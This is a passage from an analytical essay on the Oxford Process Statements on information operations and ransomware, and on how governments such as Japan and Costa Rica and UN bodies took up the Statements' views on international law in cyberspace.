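The workshop's participants agreed that states must not spread false information to their own people, online or offline. The Statement's rule is weaker, because a false official claim breaches point 4 only if it violates someone's rights. Unlike the other four Statements, this one also does not generally require a state to act against harmful operations that start on its territory and affect other countries. Point 3 comes closest, but it covers only war propaganda and incitement.

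### The limits set by freedom of expression

A government that must protect people from harmful speech may also silence its critics. Point 5 therefore requires any measure that interferes with human rights to have a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and to be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. States must also not unduly restrict freedom of expression (point 6), and must ensure that technology companies can run their services in ways consistent with their users' rights (point 7).

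Van Benthem, Dias and Hollis explain in their background paper that these tests require states to ban the speech described in Article 20. States may restrict other speech only for certain aims, including public health, national security and the rights of others. They may not restrict a statement just because it is false, since freedom of expression also protects people who are wrong.

In one example, supporters of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, used Twitter to promote a "Mineral Miracle Supplement" as protection against Covid-19. US regulators had warned that it could endanger life. The promoters were not inciting hatred, so Article 20 does not require a ban. The government must still protect people's health, and it could restrict the advertising if a milder measure, such as a public warning, would not be enough.

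The procedure matters too. Polish election law allowed a court to decide within 24 hours whether a campaign statement was untrue and to prohibit its distribution. In Brzeziński v. Poland (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states need to combat false information about candidates, but it ruled against Poland because of how the Polish courts had handled the case and the sanction they had imposed.

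David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, objected to the term "information operations", which comes from the military, because he feared it would encourage legislators to restrict too much. Other participants warned that governments quickly copy one another's restrictive laws. Milanovic observed that most of these operations take place in authoritarian or partly authoritarian states, where government press and news channels usually matter far more than social media. In such a country, point 5 makes the government that is misleading the public responsible for protecting it.

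### Disputes over lies, borders and war

The participants disagreed most about coercion. Steven Wheatley of Lancaster University argued that a lie can be coercive. If you offer someone £500 to stay in a room, they can refuse, but if you hold them down or threaten to kill them, they have no choice. Wheatley thinks they have no more choice if you falsely tell them that a gunman is outside. By the same reasoning, a foreign state coerces its target if it spreads that lie on election day to keep voters at home. He would extend this to sustained disinformation campaigns that aim to sway a country's decisions. He thinks that true information is not coercive unless a foreign state uses it to drown out every other voice.

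Some participants replied that true information can also be used to coerce, as when a blackmailer threatens to reveal it. Others thought that sharing the truth helps a people govern itself and that the law should not forbid it. The participants could not agree on whether an act must remove a state's choice to count as coercion or need only reduce its options.

Wheatley's argument is strongest for lies like the one about the gunman, where people have a lot to lose and little time to check. It is weaker for most political disinformation, because a voter who reads a false story about a candidate can still doubt it or vote as before. Van Benthem, Dias and Hollis define successful information operations as ones that persuade people rather than coerce them, although they discuss Wheatley's view at length.

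Sarah Cleveland of Columbia University said that, for cross-border operations, human rights treaties apply most readily when a state itself spreads disinformation abroad. When private groups do so from its territory, applying the treaties is at the outer limit of what human rights bodies have accepted. It is harder still to hold the state responsible for groups that operate elsewhere. Most participants agreed that the law was moving towards broader duties abroad, but the signatories referred only to people within a state's "jurisdiction", which they did not define.

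In wartime, the law allows many forms of deception. Rodenhäuser asked whether a lie could still amount to an "attack", which would bring in the rules that protect civilians from attack. He thought this unlikely if the lie encourages others to kill civilians, because the killers make their own decision. Parties to a conflict still may not encourage such killings, because humanitarian law forbids them to encourage violations, as point 8 confirms. He saw a stronger case for treating a lie as an attack if it leads displaced people into a minefield.

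### The Statement on ransomware

Ransomware is malware that encrypts data and keeps it unusable unless the victim meets a demand. Shortly before the lawyers met in July 2021, ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel in the United States, and drivers began panic buying. Criminals had also attacked Ireland's national health service. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, blamed poor defences, the rise of cryptocurrencies and countries that let the gangs operate with impunity.

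The result was ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* on ransomware. Point 2 forbids states to conduct, direct, authorise or assist ransomware operations that violate sovereignty or non-intervention or amount to a threat or use of force. It also requires states to refrain from operations that are "aimed at or result in disruption" to electoral systems, health care, electric grids, water distribution or nuclear power plants.

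The words "or result in" matter in a case like WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Vihul told the workshop that North Korea had tried to extort money but had not meant to coerce Britain over its health policy. If intervention requires an intent to coerce, WannaCry was not intervention. Under the second part of point 2, the disruption of hospitals would be enough.

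Most ransomware comes from criminals, however, so states' duties to act matter more. Point 4 requires states not to allow their territory or infrastructure to be used for ransomware operations that they know or should know about and that are contrary to the rights of other states. They must take feasible measures to stop such operations, which may include investigations, legal and technical steps, and cooperation with other states. Point 5 requires each state to protect the rights of people within its jurisdiction. Measures may include making ransomware illegal, investigating and punishing those responsible, and preventing ransom payments "to the extent possible".

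The signatories wrote only that states "may" take these measures, but the workshop report concludes that states must have an adequate legal framework, investigate incidents and, where appropriate, prosecute or extradite the perpetrators.

Lubin wanted to go further and treat ransomware as an international crime. He suggested that the 1979 convention against hostage-taking might already cover some attacks on hospitals, reasoning that the attackers had "seized" the patients. Applying the convention would give states duties designed for this kind of crime and possibly a way to bring disputes to the International Court of Justice. But this reading stretches the meaning of "seized", since hospitals under attack often move their patients elsewhere. Some participants also doubted that governments unwilling to agree on new rules would accept such a broad reading of an old treaty.

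### One attack and three governments

Suppose a gang in State A uses rented servers in State C to encrypt the computers of a food distributor in State B, then demands a ransom.

The gang's conduct counts as State A's own only if, for example, State A instructed, directed or controlled it. Vihul said that most ransomware groups have no such tie to a government and that domestic criminal law is the best way to deal with them. State A may still have a duty under point 4, but only if the attack is contrary to State B's rights. This is uncertain when a private company loses only money, because lawyers have traditionally understood sovereignty as protecting territory, not economic interests. State B has a better argument if the attack leaves shops without food.

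The duty also depends on what State A knows. It may have had no reason to suspect the gang until State B's police sent it the evidence, but after that it cannot claim ignorance. It must do what is feasible, such as opening an investigation, disabling the gang's equipment and sharing what it finds. A country with a large cybercrime unit has to do more than one with a few investigators. The measures do not have to succeed, but they must not violate human rights. State C has much the same duty once it learns about the servers, because point 4 also covers operations that come only partly from a state's territory.

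State B must protect its own people, including the distributor's staff and customers, whose personal data the gang may hold. This duty too depends on knowledge and capacity. State B would not breach it by failing to prevent an attack that nobody could have foreseen, but it might by ignoring repeated warnings about the distributor's systems. State B may also forbid the distributor to pay the ransom. That would deprive the gang of income but could ruin a company without backups. Lubin found in 2021 that only a handful of states had criminalised or otherwise deterred ransom payments.

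If State A knows about the gang and does nothing, State B may be entitled to take countermeasures, which ELAC covered in a separate workshop. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the general procedure. State B must first call on State A to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate and may not involve force.

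State B might prefer to break into the gang's computers in State A and recover the encryption keys. Vihul said lawyers still had to work out how the law classifies such an operation. State B may also lack the skills and want an ally to do it, but the Commission left open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures.

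## How governments and the United Nations responded

The health-care Statement asked governments to consider its rules when drafting national positions and negotiating with one another. A government could mention a Statement, take the same view of the law for its own reasons, or change its view because of the Process. The last would be the best evidence of influence, but it is also the hardest to prove. Much of the evidence comes from the organisers, including ELAC, which wrote in 2022 that "hardly any inter-governmental meeting" on regulating cyberspace went by without a discussion of the Process. Government and UN documents support a more modest claim.

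### Mentions at the United Nations

The organisers sent the health-care Statement to participants in the Arria-formula meeting of 22 May 2020, an informal meeting of Security Council members that adopts no decisions. Coco, who helped draft the text, wrote on a University of Essex page during the meeting that several countries planned to mention it and some already had. The Dominican Republic, a co-sponsor of the meeting, was one of the countries that mentioned the Statement.

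The Statement probably played a small part in a discussion that lasted nearly five hours and involved more than 50 countries. *Letter dated 2 July 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Estonia* (Jürgenson, 2020), a summary by the ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, does not mention it. *UN Security Council meeting highlights the cyber peace and security challenges* (Pytlak, 2020), an account for a disarmament group, does not mention it either, though neither account was meant to record everything.

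Many governments discussed attacks on hospitals. Pytlak reports that Indonesia, the United States, the European Union and others linked such attacks to an agreed norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. That norm is one of the 11 that the GGE labelled voluntary in 2015, whereas the Oxford lawyers described a binding prohibition. Egypt suggested turning the voluntary norms into binding rules. China urged prudence in applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace. Russia did not attend, because Estonia, Britain, the United States and others had stayed away from its own meeting on Crimea that week.

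At another Arria-formula meeting, in August 2020, the UN's acting assistant secretary-general for humanitarian affairs called the first two Statements important initiatives, according to ELAC. The UN's humanitarian office also mentioned the Process in a 2021 report on new technologies in aid work.

The most senior support came from Miguel de Serpa Soares, the UN's chief lawyer. On 14 December 2021, he and Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of disarmament affairs, opened a panel on the Process during an OEWG session. ELAC convened the panel with support from Japan's UN mission and Microsoft. In its notice of the event, the UN legal office called the Process "an important and meaningful initiative" and credited it with clarifying the law, but did not mention any effect on governments. ELAC later wrote that both officials had welcomed the Process's "impact on State positions".

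Serpa Soares also wrote an endorsement for ELAC's Compendium, in which he calls venues for discussing the law, such as the Oxford Process, vital. At a second side event, in March 2023, he described such discussions as a significant complement to the work of governments, according to the United Nations. In both cases he praised the forum but did not endorse any particular rule in the Statements. Even if he had, a UN official's opinion is not the practice or *opinio juris* of a state.

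ELAC also addressed the OEWG directly. Its speech, *OEWG Intervention* (2021), urged governments to discuss how the law applies to particular targets and methods instead of debating abstract rules, and noted that ELAC's five Statements were available on the OEWG's webpage. Seven months later, the OEWG reported that it "could convene discussions on specific topics related to international law" and should look for areas of consensus. ELAC took this as recognition of the importance of its approach. The recommendation resembles ELAC's proposal, but the passages ELAC quotes do not name the Process, and governments had their own reasons to look for narrower topics after years of deadlock.

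### Do general rules carry over?

"Old Habits Die Hard", a January 2021 blog post by Akande, Coco and Dias in ELAC's Compendium, answered two governments that had recently challenged the legal basis of the Statements. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schondorf, would not presume that customary rules also apply to cyber operations, and New Zealand doubted that states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

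The three authors argue that most rules are not limited to a particular setting, though they accept that some are. Freedom of navigation on the high seas, for instance, does not give ships a right to sail anywhere else. But a state may not arrest another country's serving head of state anywhere, and a party to an armed conflict may not attack civilians, whatever weapon it uses. Nobody asks for separate evidence that these rules apply in each new place or to each new weapon.

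Akande, Coco and Dias also question whether cyberspace is a separate domain at all. The term "domain" comes from the way armed forces divide up the battlefield. Cyberspace consists of cables, satellites, computers and their users, all of which have a physical location. They regard it as a set of technologies to which existing law applies, just as contract and criminal law still applied after the telephone was invented. They cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court applied existing law to a weapon newer than many of the rules.

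They argue that general rules apply to information technology by default. Anyone who wants to exclude it from a rule must show that states have excluded it in their general practice and accepted the exclusion as law.

Schondorf agrees with Akande, Coco and Dias that the scope of a customary rule depends on the practice and beliefs behind it, and that some rules are limited to one setting. They disagree about who must produce the evidence when the scope is unclear. Schondorf wants lawyers to check that a rule was not specific to land, sea or air before they apply it to computers, while the other three want the government that claims an exception to prove it. Evidence is scarce, so whichever side has to provide it will often lose.

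The Oxford lawyers have the better argument about rules that courts and states have always expressed in general terms, such as the prohibition of force. But presuming that a rule applies to cyberspace does not settle what it requires there. A government may agree that sovereignty protects computers and still deny that disabling a hospital's network for a week violates it. Akande, Coco and Dias acknowledge that the technology's speed and reach may require lawyers to tie up such "loose ends".

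### Voluntary norms and binding duties

The second part of the post discusses the GGE's voluntary norms, one of which closely resembles the Corfu Channel duty. A government might infer from this norm's inclusion that states had reduced the duty to a recommendation, at least in cyberspace.

Akande, Coco and Dias respond by citing another norm from the same list, under which a state should not conduct cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. If being on the list made this norm optional, states could disregard obligations that the norm itself describes as legal. They also quote a draft OEWG report, which says that norms "do not replace or alter" states' legal obligations, and name seven governments that regard the norms as complementing the law: Australia, Brazil, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Germany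 and Poland.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that the list cancelled an existing duty, but a weaker one to New Zealand, which doubted that the duty was ever binding in cyberspace. To prove that it was, the Oxford lawyers have to rely on the Corfu Channel judgment and the argument that general rules apply to cyberspace by default.

Britain was one of the seven governments on their list, but in June 2021 it said that states' description of the norm as non-binding indicated that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace. Britain could therefore accept that norms leave legal duties intact and still conclude that no customary duty of due diligence yet existed in cyberspace.

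### Governments that took the same view

Japan agreed with the Oxford lawyers on both points. In its *Basic Position of the Government of Japan on International Law*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in May 2021, the government holds that existing law applies to cyber operations and that a legal duty remains binding even if it also appears among the voluntary norms. It adds in a footnote that "cyberspace" does not mean a space outside the real world.

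The first Oxford Statement leaves out the legal basis for protecting hospitals from cyber operations, but Japan supplies one. It says that a cyber operation that damages or disables medical institutions may violate sovereignty and, depending on the circumstances, may also be unlawful intervention. Japan also regards due diligence as a legal obligation, which is useful when a victim cannot prove that a government was behind an attack. But it says the outer limit of this duty is unclear, and it gives only one, cautious example. In that example, a state gives money or other support to a group on its territory, another government has given the state a credible warning about the group, and the group may be about to cause serious harm, such as damage to critical infrastructure. Japan presumes that the state must then use its influence to stop the group. Most ransomware gangs would fall outside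 this example because they have no such state support, whereas the Oxford Statement on ransomware covers them.

Japan paid for part of the Process but does not name it in its position. The position refers to the Tallinn Manuals and to "multi-stakeholder fora, including ones led by Japan", which could include the Oxford workshops. Mikanagi's background paper is another link, because it draws on the same judgment on genocide in Bosnia as the position. Since he worked for the ministry that published the position, the idea of using that judgment may have come to Oxford from the Japanese government.

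In spring 2020, before the Process began, the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against attackers on its territory, and twelve other countries joined the call. The organisers cite this appeal in the post that launched the health-care Statement. In 2024 the EU announced a common declaration on international law in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* records, in a summary of an OEWG session, that all EU members and several other states supported the declaration, which covers due diligence and humanitarian law. The African Union also published a common position, according to Digital Watch's summary of a later part of the discussion.

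China objects for a different reason. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-backed project on cyber diplomacy, China consistently favours new legal instruments designed for cyberspace. It also wants a universal consensus on how the law applies, and is sceptical of attempts by regions or small groups of countries to agree on this themselves. Akande, Coco and Dias accept that states can write new rules, but insist that the existing ones apply until then. A government that wants a new treaty has little reason to help fill gaps in existing law, especially through a process led by academics in Britain and the United States.

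### Costa Rica's use of the Statements

Costa Rica has gone further than Japan in acknowledging the Process. Its foreign ministry submitted a national position to the OEWG on 21 July 2023, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Costa Rica (2023)*. Costa Rica writes in the document that it "was guided by academic projects" and names the Tallinn Manual, the Oxford Process and the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of case studies.

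Costa Rica uses the Oxford Statements as legal authority in its footnotes, which goes further than mentioning them in a speech. It cites the Statements on ransomware and elections to support its view that a state must act against both kinds of operation from its territory, even if the perpetrators are private. It also cites the report of the supply-chain workshop to support its claim that the way a state carries out a surveillance operation can break international law.

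Costa Rica also shares the organisers' general approach. It holds that existing law applies fully to information technology, that cyber-specific practice can help work out the details, and that voluntary norms complement the law without replacing it. It describes due diligence as a standard found in several rules, much as Coco and Dias do.

On several questions that the Statements leave open, Costa Rica commits itself to an answer:

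- **Sovereignty.** A state can violate it by disabling computers abroad, and ransomware that stops a system or database from working as intended may be enough. There need not be any physical damage.
- **Coercion.** An operation can be coercive because of its intention, its methods or its effects. Ransomware that cripples public services is a leading example of unlawful intervention.
- **Human rights.** A state owes duties to people abroad if it has power or effective control over their enjoyment of a right, whatever the distance.
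- **Countermeasures.** Other states may take them if the injured state asks for help, or if the wrongdoer has broken an obligation owed to all states.

If a foreign intelligence service disabled a hospital, Costa Rica's lawyers could use their government's stated views to name the rules it had broken, which they could not do from the health-care Statement alone. Under those views, they could also ask an ally to take countermeasures. Other governments reject some of Costa Rica's views, but they are potential evidence of *opinio juris*, unlike the opinions of the Statement's signatories.

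It is still unclear whether the Process changed Costa Rica's position. The country had a strong motive of its own, because in 2022 hackers encrypted government systems, disrupted finance, social security and health care, and demanded a ransom and changes in policy. It also drew on several sources. It cites the Tallinn Manual far more often than the Oxford texts, and it mentions the work of the Inter-American Juridical Committee, of which Hollis was a member. In a Lawfare article, Hollis and his co-authors observe that the government had clearly studied other states' positions too, and that it joined the majority on sovereignty. To prove a change, one would need an earlier position that differed from the 2023 one, or an account by the officials who drafted the 2023 position.

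### Workshops since 2022

Since the Compendium appeared in October 2022, the organisers have worked more closely with the officials who write national positions. In October 2023 they held a two-day meeting at Yale Law School with foreign ministry staff and legal advisers. Its four sessions covered subjects such as private companies and how international rules develop, as a research fellow from Temple recalls in Loubeau's *An Inside Perspective* (2024).

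The next workshop took place in Ljubljana on 4 September 2024. Slovenia's foreign ministry and information security office convened it with the Process, the University of Ljubljana's law faculty and Microsoft. The university's provisional programme, *The Clarification and Development of Rules of International Law Applicable to Cyberspace* (2024), moved far from the earlier subjects of hospitals and ransomware. Speakers were to discuss how lawyers interpret treaties and identify custom, what legal weight national positions have, and how arguments about cyberspace might affect international law elsewhere. A government that adopts a loose definition of coercion to deal with hackers, for example, may later face the same definition in a dispute over trade sanctions.

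The last session was closed to the public. Hollis was to moderate a discussion among government lawyers from Britain, Austria, Germany and Estonia about developing national positions. All four governments were European, but lawyers from Egypt's UN mission and the US State Department were on the programme for an earlier, open session. Officials can admit doubts and compare drafts more freely in private, so if the Process does change governments' views, a closed session is a likely place for it to happen. But outsiders cannot trace such influence unless a government acknowledges it, as Costa Rica did.

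Like ELAC, UNIDIR helps governments develop national positions. Its *International law* (2026) refers readers to the institute's 2024 guide to good practices for doing so.

A further workshop, "Building Bridges", extended the subject to artificial intelligence. The Process organised it with the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which reported on it in February 2026. Participants looked at how to connect the separate intergovernmental debates on AI and cyberspace. They also discussed how cybercrime, international crimes committed by cyber means and state operations overlap, and how to hold those responsible to account, including through international courts. *Building Bridges* (2026) describes the panels but does not mention a Statement or any other agreed text.

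### The end of the OEWG and Akande's election

In July 2025, governments in the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) adopted its final report by consensus. They reaffirmed that international law applies to states' use of information technology, but did not settle the disputes over sovereignty, coercion or due diligence. In 2023, the OEWG had called on states to hold focused discussions on how the law applies and to publish their views voluntarily. Its final report left that work to the permanent Global Mechanism.

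The Mechanism has plenary meetings and two thematic groups, one on specific challenges in the security of information technology and the other on helping states build their capacity. The first group could suit the Oxford method, since delegates might discuss attacks on hospitals without first agreeing on a theory of sovereignty. But neither group deals solely with international law, and any text requires the consent of governments that disagree about much more than legal details.

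On 3 November 2026 the UN General Assembly and Security Council elected Akande to the International Court of Justice for a nine-year term beginning in February 2027. The Court's Statute bars judges from any other professional occupation, so he will probably have to stop convening the Process. The website of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict lists Hollis as the only other convener.
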